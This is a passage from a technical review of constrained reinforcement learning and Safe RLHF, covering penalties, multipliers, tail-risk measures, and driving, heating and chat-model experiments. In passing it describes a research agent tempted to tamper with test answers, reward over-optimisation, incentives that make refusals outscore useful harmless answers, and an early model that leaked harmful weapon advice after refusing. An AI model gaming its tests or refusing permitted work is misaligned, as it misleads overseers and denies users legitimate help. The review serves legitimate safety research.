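Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, commonly sets the limit at 25. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to such limits for guidelines that protect people. They accept them for things like battery use or wear, but argue that no amount of colliding with people is acceptable. They also argue that a limit above zero mixes up what the developer wants with a setting that the developer tunes until training works.

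A budget of zero permits no violations, but the multiplier can then never fall, so the Lagrangian method becomes a penalty that grows until the violations stop. The 2019 duality result and the convergence proof for *CSPO* also do not apply, because both require that some policy stay strictly below the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

With a zero budget, on the other hand, a fixed penalty can work. The optimum in the example is now honest work every time, and any P above 0.6 produces it. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version for systems without randomness. They start from the observation that some states are doomed before anything has gone wrong, such as a car that is too close to a wall to brake. If failure follows within T steps of entering a doomed state, a penalty is large enough when

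P > (G − V) / γᵀ.

G is an upper bound on what the system could gain by leaving the safe region, V is the lowest value of any state from which it can stay safe, and γ is the discount factor, the weight that training gives to a reward one step later. Dividing by γᵀ makes up for the delay before the penalty arrives, so a short-sighted agent needs a very large penalty to be safe. With γ = 0.9, a failure 10 steps away multiplies the required penalty by about 3, and a failure 50 steps away by 194.

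Any penalty above the threshold also produces a safe policy with the highest reward a safe policy can get. The research agent's penalty also had an upper limit, because false flags made honest work not worth doing. Massiani and colleagues' systems have no such limit, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. They warn, though, that very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve, so the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a similar argument by treating an unsafe state as a trap that gives a reward of −C at every step forever. C has to be large enough that ending up in the trap is worse than the least rewarding way of staying safe.

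Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance, so that even a careful agent may slip. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, even if that is above zero. Their formula sets the reward for an unsafe ending at

(lowest reward − highest reward) × D / C,

or at the lowest ordinary reward if that is lower still. D is the longest expected time to reach an ending under any policy. C, which has nothing to do with the trap above, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have certain results and approaches 0 as chance takes over. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, for example, a D of 50 and a C of 0.5 would put the penalty at 110.

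A four-state example shows why an ordinary penalty can be too small. The agent loses 1 point per step, an unsafe exit is one step away and the goal is two steps away. If the unsafe exit also loses it only 1 point, the best policy is to take that exit, because doing so ends the losses sooner. With a penalty above 2, the best policy is to go to the goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that their formula gives the exact threshold in general, but in some versions of this example a smaller penalty, calculated without the factor D, was enough.

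The formula also rules out inaction, because it counts only policies that are certain to end and treats never finishing as infinitely bad. But the research agent could always hand in nothing, and no penalty for violations would make that option worse.

Developers can rarely calculate the exact penalty, since D and C depend on every possible policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead let the agent estimate it during training from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has predicted so far. That gap can only widen, so the penalty can only grow, much like a multiplier with a budget of zero. They tested penalties of different sizes on a small grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own, and found that larger penalties slowed learning. In simulated robot navigation, they report that their method completed tasks while avoiding hazards, whereas Lagrangian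 training and CPO often violated the limit even with a budget of zero.

### Learning to be safe without giving up the task

Wagner and colleagues attribute such failures to how training reduces cost to zero. With Lagrangian methods, a small multiplier leaves the policy unsafe and a large one makes it so cautious that it barely does the task. Whenever the next update cannot reach a policy that meets the limit, CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost, regardless of reward.

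In a small example, one action from the starting point leads to a second decision, where the agent can either act safely and earn a reward or act unsafely. The ideal policy always reaches the second decision and acts safely there. But while the agent still sometimes acts unsafely, reaching that decision increases the expected number of violations. CPO never makes the agent reach it more often, even after unsafe actions there become rare. If the initial policy reaches it 10% of the time, the agent can therefore never earn more than a tenth of the available reward. Similarly, a research agent might learn to avoid the data folder rather than to leave the test answers alone.

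*SB-TRPO* requires less of each update. The cost must fall by at least a fixed fraction of the largest reduction that one small step could achieve, which leaves the rest of the step free to improve reward. If the current cost is 10 and the best possible step would bring it to 8, a fraction of 0.7 requires a cost of at most 8.6. For finite problems, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost, and the highest reward available at that cost, for any fraction strictly between zero and one. The version that runs on neural networks has weaker guarantees. If the steps are small, it improves both cost and reward when the two do not pull the policy in opposite directions. Wagner and colleagues report high safety and strong task performance on Safety Gymnasium tasks.

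### Averages and rare disasters

Because the limit applies to the average violation per attempt, a limit of 1 allows a policy that scratches the car's bumper in every attempt, if a scratch counts as 1. It also allows a policy that wrecks the car in one attempt out of a hundred and does no other damage, if a wreck counts as 100.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, describes several alternatives to a limit on the average. A chance constraint limits the probability that an attempt's cost exceeds a threshold. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst attempts, for example the worst 5%. The expected excess counts only the part of each attempt's cost above the threshold. An almost-sure constraint requires every attempt's cost to stay under the threshold with probability 1.

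| Measure, with a threshold of 1 | Cost 1 in every attempt | Cost 100 once in a hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | 0 | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of attempts | 1 | 20 |
| Expected excess | 0 | 0.99 |
| Highest cost | 1 | 100 |

A chance constraint also has a weakness, because it limits the probability of exceeding the limit but not the size of the excess. If the developer tolerates a 1% chance of going over, a cost of 10,000 is as acceptable as a cost of 100. CVaR and expected excess both rise with the size of the excess.

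To follow these limits, the policy needs information about how much cost it has already run up. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 units should drive more carefully than one that has used none, but a policy that observes only the robot's surroundings gets the same input in both cases. Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues, therefore adds a running record of the cost to what the policy observes. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, any attempt that exceeds the limit gets a reward of minus infinity. The method thus works much like a gate that allows cost up to the limit without penalty, except that a gate would give a reward of zero to an attempt that exceeds it.

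Jiang and colleagues use a finite penalty and apply it only to attempts that exceed the limit. A Lagrangian penalty applies to all cost, including cost that the limit allows. In their example, the limit is 4, a safe route has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and two risky routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. The Lagrangian penalty must exceed 2.5 per unit of cost to make the safe route the best choice, because it applies to the safe route too. Under their rule, anything above 1 is enough. Neither method finds the best policy for a limit on average cost, which would split attempts evenly between safe and risky routes for an average reward of 5.5. The safe route is best if the limit applies to each attempt. Their training starts with a large penalty and cuts it by 5% whenever no recent attempt has exceeded the limit, to keep the policy from becoming overly conservative.

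Moghimi and Ávila Pires keep the multiplier but attach it to the expected excess. The policy also observes its running cost. Because excess can't be negative, a limit of zero would bring back the multiplier that never falls, so their update first subtracts a small tolerance. They tested the method on a simulated car that drives to goals among hazards, and compared it with a version that limited ordinary expected cost. That version kept its average cost just below the budget, but individual attempts often went over, sometimes to more than twice the budget. Limiting the excess almost eliminated the overruns and reduced the reward only slightly.

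Because the remaining budget is an input to the policy, the developer can change the limit after training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran one trained policy under a range of budgets and found that its reward rose with the budget. A developer could choose a budget by looking at how much reward each increase adds, instead of guessing one in advance. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that the method outperformed every baseline on all sixteen navigation tasks and matched or beat them on six tasks with speed limits.

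### Limits that must hold at every step

Some guidelines apply at every moment, such as a maximum tilt for a drone. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of enforcing such a limit. The agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart, or a drone that moves in two dimensions, and choose how long to wait between control signals. Longer waits reduce communication but let the system drift. In one design, a safety program predicts the next state and switches to a simple backup controller if the prediction crosses the limit. In the other, training penalises the agent based on the same prediction, and a multiplier scales the penalty.

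The Lagrangian agents did worse on both measures. Their waits were 21% to 52% shorter. On the drone, their rate of hard violations was 35.4% at the best point in training and 59.35% at the end. The takeover program had no hard violations, by construction. On the pendulum, the final Lagrangian rate averaged 43% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so a developer who trained only once might have seen almost any rate.

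A Lagrangian agent did better when Haroon and colleagues used a more complex drone and a different learning algorithm, which rewards some randomness in the policy. It had no hard violations in the tested flights and waited about as long as the protected agent. They credit the randomness with keeping the policy away from the limit. Because both the drone and the algorithm had changed, the result doesn't show which change mattered, and it doesn't guarantee that other flights would have no hard violations.

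### Heating buildings

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a fixed penalty with a multiplier. Its controllers heat and cool simulated office buildings. The score, where lower is better, is a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). The requirement is to keep every room within its comfort range.

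The first experiment used a controller that calculates each action from a model of the building, with no learning. One version treated the comfort range as a strict limit and another as a penalty. In theory, the two should coincide once the penalty exceeds the shadow price, which is the extra energy and carbon needed to remove one more unit of discomfort. The results on 30 training scenarios were consistent with this. A penalty of 10,000 came within 0.2% of the strict limit. At 3,000 the overall score was 7.5% worse, and at 1,000 the controller did almost nothing to maintain comfort.

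But the shadow price varies between buildings. On 48 new buildings, the penalty of 10,000 was 3.9% worse than the strict limit on average and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, though there was no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. The penalty of 3,000, tolerable before, was 379% worse. A penalty ten times larger than the tuned one matched the strict limit everywhere but left no room for trade-offs. Developers sometimes want a trade-off. When Chen and colleagues scored the same runs with a comfort weight of only 0.006, a weak penalty beat the strict limit by 28%.

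They then trained neural-network controllers in three ways. The first used the score's fixed weights. The second started from those weights but multiplied the discomfort term by m, which rose whenever discomfort exceeded a small limit. The third kept the fixed weights, but a filter replaced each action with the nearest one that a model of the room predicted would be comfortable. The table gives discomfort per step on held-out scenarios, with the total score in brackets, both in thousandths.

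| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 (92.3) | 21.3 (93.2) | 0.14 (61.4) |
| 400,000 | 5.7 (49.9) | 2.2 (46.6) | 0.10 (43.7) |
| 1.2 million | 10.1 (48.7) | 0.6 (37.8) | 0.12 (40.0) |
| 3 million | 21.2 (47.1) | 1.6 (28.0) | 0.13 (57.2) |

The filter kept rooms comfortable from the start, but its energy use and emissions got worse late in training. Chen and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that the algorithm gave credit to the action the policy proposed rather than the filtered action the building received. The figures are averages of three runs up to 400,000 steps and only two after that, so small differences mean little, but the gap in discomfort between the fixed penalty and the multiplier is not small.

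The fixed penalty should have worked, according to the theory of exact penalties. Its weight on comfort was about four times the shadow price, so the best policy under it was also the best policy that keeps rooms comfortable, but training did not find that policy. Chen and colleagues guess that the signal was too weak, because all the rooms in a building shared a single reward and one cold room barely changed it. The multiplier gave discomfort more weight, rising from 1 to between 19 and 30 in the first 400,000 steps and ending at 61 in one run and 50 in the other. It kept rising because discomfort during training fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty, so in practice it behaved as if the budget were zero.

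It is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the weight, because Chen and colleagues tried only one fixed penalty, the one built into the score. A fixed penalty 50 times larger, applied from the first step, might have produced the same behavior, or it might have outweighed energy and carbon before the controller had learned anything about heating.

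## Driving: all three designs trained on one task

The heating experiment compared a fixed penalty with a multiplier, but it had no gate. Girgis and colleagues trained one driving model with all three designs. The model has 3 billion parameters, takes camera images of the road and writes out the car's path for the next four seconds as text. On their test scenes, training with a gate or with fixed weights made the model drive worse, and training with constraints made it drive better.

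### A test score with a gate built in

The test is NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark that Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. A simulator carries out each planned path and checks it against four rules: the car must not cause a collision, leave the drivable area, drive in the wrong direction or run a red light. Five further terms measure the quality of the driving. Progress along the route and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2. The score is

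score = (product of the four rule terms) × (weighted average of the five quality terms).

A plan scores (5 × 0.8 + 11)/16, or 0.94, if it keeps every rule, makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect. The same plan would score 0 if it ran a red light. Some breaches only halve the score, because the collision and direction terms can also be one half, although Girgis and colleagues describe every breach as reducing the score to 0.

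The simulator ignores a breach if the human driver recorded in the same scene committed it too, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. This removes some false alarms, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could also hide real failures, since human drivers are not always safe.

The test has two stages. Stage 1 uses 450 recorded scenes. Stage 2 tests whether the car can recover after ending up somewhere slightly different from the human driver, using 5,462 computer-generated views of what it would see from there. The official leaderboard multiplies the two stages' scores scene by scene before averaging. *CodeWAM* (2026), a paper on another driving model, points out that multiplying the two stage averages gives a different number. Girgis and colleagues report the stages separately, so their results can't be compared with the leaderboard's totals.

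### Three rewards for the same model

The starting model had learned to drive by imitating human drivers. Girgis and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on about 11,000 more scenes, and the model made 16 attempts at each.

The gated design used the benchmark score itself as the reward. The fixed-weight design used a weighted sum of the collision, drivable-area and direction terms and the quality average. A plan that breaks a rule loses that rule's weight, so the weights act as penalties. One version gave all four terms a weight of 0.25. The other used weights tuned to the starting model's behaviour: 0.8 for the drivable area, the rule the model broke most often, 0.1 for collisions, and 0.05 each for direction and quality. The constrained design used the quality average as the reward and set a compliance target of 99% for each of the three rules. The fixed-weight and constrained designs left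 out red lights because the model almost never ran them.

Girgis and colleagues ran the weighted and constrained designs in two ways. In one, they added the terms and then applied GRPO's normalisation to the total. In the other, they normalised each term separately and then added them. In the table, the collision, road and progress columns are from stage 1, and higher is better in every column.

| Training | No collision | Stays on road | Progress | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 |
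|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Gate | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Equal weights, added first | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalised first | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned weights, added first | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned weights, normalised first | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
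| Constraints, added first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, normalised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Nearly all the difference in score comes from the rules. Multiplying a model's four average rule terms gives a rough estimate of the fraction of its score that is left after rule breaches. This is 0.73 for the starting model, 0.67 for the gate and 0.88 for the better of the constrained runs. Dividing the stage 1 scores by these fractions gives an average quality of about 0.9 in all three cases.

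### Why the gate made the car bolder

The model trained with the gate scored lower after training than before on the measure it was trained to raise. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the training signal lost when a breach cancels the reward. Losing that signal would explain a failure to improve, but it doesn't explain the decline.

As the model got worse, its progress rose from 0.836 to 0.944, while its collision term fell from 0.953 to 0.897. Its planned path also moved further from the human driver's, from an average distance of 2.5 metres to 6.9. Under the benchmark's own formula, the gain in progress did not make up for the fall in the collision term, because progress counts for 5/16 of the quality average and the gain added only about 0.03 to it.

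The gate alone does not explain the boldness. Girgis and colleagues also trained the model on the gated score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards and compares each attempt with that prediction instead of with a group of attempts. That model's collision term stayed close to its starting value, at 0.944.

GRPO's normalisation may explain the difference. Suppose all 16 plans for an easy scene follow the rules and are perfect except for progress, which is 0.80 for half of them and 0.85 for the other half. Their scores are 0.938 and 0.953, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1 and +1. In another scene, one plan crashes and scores 0, while the other fifteen score 0.938. The crash gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. The crash lowers the score 60 times as much as the slower driving does, but the gap between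 the advantages is only about twice as wide.

If most training scenes are easy, the model then gets frequent strong pushes towards speed and only occasional pushes towards caution. This is conjecture, and PPO differs from GRPO in other ways too. The conjecture fits the fixed-weight runs, which all used GRPO and all made the car drive less cautiously. The test scenes were also chosen to be hard, so faster driving may have raised the score in training and lowered it only on the test.

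In the better constrained run, progress instead fell to 0.796, slightly below the starting model, and the share of plans that stayed on the road rose from 79% to 93%. The collision term barely changed at stage 1 but rose from 0.800 to 0.853 at stage 2. The car still made about 80% of the possible progress, so it had not learned inaction. Strong planners on this benchmark often make similar or less progress. Cao and colleagues list six entries from other groups in a leaderboard snapshot from March 2026. The four best made between 67% and 80% of the possible progress at stage 1, compared with 84% for the other two.

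Constraints also helped under PPO. The Lagrangian version scored 0.737 at stage 1 and 0.536 at stage 2, which is lower than constrained GRPO on the recorded scenes but higher on the recovery test.

### What normalising does to a multiplier

With tuned weights, the penalty for leaving the road was 0.8, sixteen times the most a plan could gain from progress and comfort combined (0.05). Even so, when the trainer added the terms together first, the share of plans that stayed on the road fell from 79% to 64%.

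For example, suppose the weight on quality is 0.05 and the weight on leaving the road is 0.95. In one scene, the model makes eight plans that all stay on the road, four with a quality of 0.90 and four with 0.94.

If the trainer adds the terms first:

1. The plans have no cost, so their totals are 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047.
2. The mean is 0.046 and the standard deviation is 0.001.
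3. The advantages are −1 and +1.

The weight of 0.05 has cancelled out, just as the size of a penalty does in a group with no successes. However high the multiplier on leaving the road goes, training on this scene pushes the model at full strength towards higher quality, which includes faster driving.

If the trainer normalises first, the quality terms become −1 and +1, and the weight then reduces them to −0.05 and +0.05. The cost is the same for all eight plans, so it contributes nothing. The push towards quality is a twentieth as strong, as intended with a weight of 0.05.

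Girgis and colleagues prove the general rule. Adding first gives each normalised term an effective weight of

weight × (standard deviation of the term) / (standard deviation of the total),

with both standard deviations taken within the group. In the example, quality has a standard deviation of 0.02, so its effective weight is 0.05 × 0.02/0.001, or 1. If one of the eight plans leaves the road, the standard deviation of the total jumps to about 0.31, and the effective weight of quality drops to about 0.003. The developer set it to 0.05 in both scenes.

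Adding first still ranks the plans within one scene correctly by their weighted total, but it gives scenes where nothing goes wrong far too much influence relative to other scenes.

The training curves fit this account. When the trainer used constraints and added before normalising, the multiplier for staying on the road climbed almost to its maximum and the weight on quality fell almost to zero. Compliance still stayed below 99% throughout, and progress kept rising until late in training. When it normalised first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress fell along with its weight. At around 2,500 steps, collisions became more common, and the collision multiplier rose sharply in response.

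In a toy problem, the same mistake produced too much caution. Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to cross a ten-by-ten grid in which a fifth of the squares were lava. Reaching the goal earned 1, and there were separate penalties for stepping on lava and letting a battery run low. When they added the terms first, a lava weight of just 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely. The cancellation explains this too. If every attempt in a group reaches the goal, or none does, the attempts differ only in their penalties, and even a tiny penalty weight has the same effect as a large one.

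They then set a 1% limit on both violation rates and repeated the training five times. Normalising before adding gave steadier learning and a higher success rate, but the violation rates rose to the limits. They stayed near zero when adding came first.

Normalising each term separately has the side effect that the penalty for leaving the road depends on how many plans do so. If one plan in sixteen leaves the road, its normalised cost is 3.87. If eight do, each has a normalised cost of 1, although each breach is just as bad. If all sixteen do, the normalised cost is zero for every plan, and no multiplier can discourage them. The multiplier therefore no longer sets the exact penalty for a violation, as it does in the theory of Lagrangian methods. It still rises for as long as violations exceed the limit, which probably matters more in practice.

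### How far the driving result goes

Constrained training did not reach 99% compliance on the test. At stage 1, the better run scored 0.957 for collisions, 0.928 for staying on the road and 0.989 for direction. At stage 2, it scored 0.853, 0.830 and 0.897. The multipliers respond only to violations in training, so a model that meets a limit there can still break it on harder or unfamiliar scenes. The constrained run that added the terms first scored slightly below the starting model at stage 2.

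A target of 99% also does not show how the method would behave with a budget of zero. If a target is too strict for the model to meet, that rule takes weight from everything else, because the weights add up to one. Girgis and colleagues warn that this could stop progress on the other rules altogether.

The researchers were testing their own method and report no repeated driving runs, so it is hard to know how much of a difference like 0.774 against 0.743 is luck. The gap between the better constrained run and the gate, 0.16 at stage 1 and 0.14 at stage 2, is less likely to be due to chance, especially because constraints also improved the model under PPO.

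The case against fixed weights is weaker than it looks in the table. Girgis and colleagues tried two sets of weights, and the tuned set, normalised first, came within 0.03 of the starting model at stage 1. A third set might have beaten it, but testing each guess would take a full training run of nearly 20 hours on eight processors.

The case against the gate is also specific to this setting, and gates have beaten weighted sums in some language-model experiments. Here, the starting model already broke at least one rule in a sizeable share of scenes, and the reward that the gate controlled favoured speed. The simulator also detected every collision, so the driving model could not gain anything by hiding one.

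### The same method on robot arms

*SafeDojo* applies the separately normalised method to models that control robot arms, using a learned video model in place of the real world during training. It doesn't test a gate, so it can't confirm the main driving result. It compares a multiplier that changes during training with one fixed at the same starting value of 0.3, on a single task of moving a bowl to a plate. The fixed multiplier gave 68% task success and 46% success without a collision, compared with 60% and 48% for the changing one. The two-point difference in collision-free success on one task is too small to favour either.

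The moving multiplier's starting value made far more difference. Values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 gave collision-free success rates of 38%, 58%, 48% and 26%, respectively. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates and the multiplier moves in small steps, so it had little time to correct a bad starting value, and the developer was in effect still choosing a penalty by hand.

Across all sixteen simulated tasks, with obstacles placed as in training, *SafeDojo* reached 53% collision-free success, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, the best earlier method. SafeVLA also uses constraints, so the gain is weak evidence about constraints themselves. When the obstacles were moved, both methods scored just under 50%. Safety and task success mostly rose together in these tasks, because an arm that hits an obstacle tends to lose its grip or knock the target away. In the driving test, more progress came with more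 collisions, so the designs had to trade one off against the other.

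## Safe RLHF: harmfulness as a constraint on a language model

No simple program can count a chat model's harmful answers the way a driving simulator can count collisions exactly, so a developer who wants to limit harm has to estimate it first. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to predict human judgements of harm and used its scores as the cost in constrained training. The method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chat assistants. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant trains on the reward model's scores.

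Dai and colleagues believe they were the first to combine RLHF with constrained training. Their experiments are now dated because they used a 7-billion-parameter model, built on Meta's first LLaMA, that answered only single questions. But later papers still start from their formulation, and several dispute how much protection it gives.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a model might answer thoroughly or refuse. An annotator who must pick one overall winner has to weigh the helpfulness of the thorough answer against its harm. Dai and colleagues instead asked annotators to judge separately whether each answer was safe in all 14 categories of harm, which answer was more helpful, and which was less harmful. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. A model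 trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less on harm.

The reward model gives each answer a score R and puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero. A cost needs one, because the budget has to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The cost model therefore also learns from the safety labels. For each pair, its training minimises

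−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), answer 1 is the more harmful of the two, and s is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the pair. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

On test data, the cost model put 96% of answers on the correct side of zero in the first round of training and about 85% in the two later rounds, so its error rate as a monitor is substantial.

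### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every answer, so that no answer could cost more than zero. They then replaced it with a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. The budget was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. After each batch, the trainer updates the multiplier by

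log m ← log m + α × m × (average cost − budget).

The trainer updates the logarithm of m, so m never reaches zero. With m = 1 and α = 0.01, an average cost 5 points above the limit raises m by about 5%. The trainer also divides the combined objective by 1 + m, so at m = 9 helpfulness gets a tenth of the weight and harm gets nine tenths.

Dai and colleagues began each round by collecting new answers and human labels, which they used to train new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also tried to get harmful answers from the current model and added the prompts that worked to their prompt set. One early model refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed which weapons would be suitable.

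Over the three rounds, the share of answers that human annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 above it for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

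These figures measure the combined effect of everything that changed over the three rounds, including the new labels and the attack prompts. Some of the test prompts came from the same attacks. The evidence for the multiplier itself comes from a separate experiment.

### The comparison with fixed weights

For that experiment, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − P × C with P fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of the original model. When P was 0.5 or below, the models became more helpful but less harmless, and when P was 5 or above, the reverse happened. Setting P to 1 or 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still improved the model more.

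Part of the explanation may be that this cost can be negative. When cost counts violations, as in most of the earlier cases, a harmless attempt costs zero, which is the minimum. Here, a model trained with P = 5 gains 5 points by lowering the cost of an answer from −3 to −4, even though both answers are harmless. A refusal can therefore score higher than a useful answer even when neither is harmful. With a budget, m shrinks once the average cost is low enough, and so does the incentive to lower it further.

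The experiment still doesn't show that m has to change during training. Dai and colleagues tried no fixed weight between 2 and 5, and they didn't rerun training with P fixed at the value where m settled. That run would have separated the benefit of adjusting the weight during training from the benefit of finding a good weight. They also report no repeated runs and used only GPT-4 as a judge.

Later papers changed several parts of the method. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the constraint to direct preference optimisation, which trains on human comparisons without a reinforcement learning stage. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the separately trained reward and cost models, treats a conversation as a continuing process, and proves that its training converges. *Provable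 Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the limits on harm, including those run only to collect feedback.

### Stopping before a reward goes bad

Another weakness of learned scores is that training can push them too far. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and past some point higher-scoring answers are worse. They may be wordy, for example, or invent facts to sound expert. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as *Safe RLHF*, used constraints to prevent it.

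Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply matched the wording of a human reference, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak a proxy point. The two rewards were correlated, and the best combination of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so a developer can't find each limit in isolation.

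Their constrained methods use these points as targets. In one version, the model stays as close as it can to the original GPT-2 while each reward reaches at least its proxy point. In another, each reward must equal its proxy point, so the multiplier can turn negative and push down a reward that has overshot. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved evaluation scores. Finding the proxy points takes extra ratings, either from several full training runs or from a search during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the approach to use a reward model based on a language model instead of the original rule-based rewards.

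The same reasoning applies to Safe RLHF's cost model, which is also an approximation. A large fixed weight keeps pushing the modelled cost down into a range where the scores may no longer match human judgements of harm. A budget removes much of that pressure if the developer sets it where the cost model is still reliable.

### What an average can hide

The limit on average cost allows some harmful answers that the limit on every answer would have ruled out. Suppose the average cost can be at most −3. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, so a model that gives one extremely harmful answer in ten stays within the limit. Very harmless answers have negative costs, so they can cancel out a harmful one, whereas safe plans in the driving example could only dilute the cost of a crash.

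Only experiments can show whether trained models exploit this gap. In simulated navigation, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that the worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, although the average across all episodes can look compliant. After Safe RLHF's third round, 2.45% of answers were still harmful. That rate is low, but it doesn't measure how bad those answers were.

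*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions. For every level of cost, the trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed that level, so harmless answers can't make up for an increase in very harmful ones. But the protection depends on how safe the reference model is. If it gives dangerous answers 5% of the time, the trained model may do so too.

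### A safety test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different uncertainty. A developer sees only a sample of answers, and a model that meets the budget on that sample may exceed it on others. Their method, HC-RLHF, still uses a multiplier but trains against a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

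average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ budget.

K grows with the confidence the developer wants and shrinks with larger samples. After training, the model answers prompts held back from training, and a statistical test computes an upper bound on the model's true average cost. If the bound is over budget, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

For example, suppose the budget is 0, the average cost on the held-back prompts is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is about −0.10 with 4,000 prompts, so the model passes. With 400 prompts and the same average, the upper bound is about +0.12, so the model fails and the developer gets no model.

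If the developer chooses 90% confidence, the method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost is over budget. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it still allows rare, very harmful answers, as Safe RLHF does. A model whose answers have a cost of −0.5, except for one in a hundred with a cost of +20, would easily pass the test on 4,000 prompts. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold once people rephrase requests to evade detection.

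A further problem is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety-label terms. A loss built from comparisons doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount, so it doesn't tie a score of zero to the line people draw between harmless and harmful answers. The test can then show with high confidence that the average score is below a number with no clear meaning.

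They ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,000 training examples, and none returned an unsafe model by their measure. This is weaker support than it sounds, because even if the true rate of unsafe models were the maximum permitted 10%, 30 trials would produce none about 4% of the time. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

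HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were compared on a 3-billion-parameter model at five budgets. Both met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Each comparison was a single run. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for harmlessness 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29%, and the rest were ties. The figures for helpfulness were 55% and 30%, so the pessimistic constraint didn't make the model less helpful in this test.

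### A fixed penalty that acts only above the budget

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier. They train on

average reward − P × max(0, average cost − d),

where P is fixed and d is the budget. While the average cost is over budget, training pushes it down with weight P. Once it is within budget, the penalty vanishes and only the reward matters, apart from the usual KL term.

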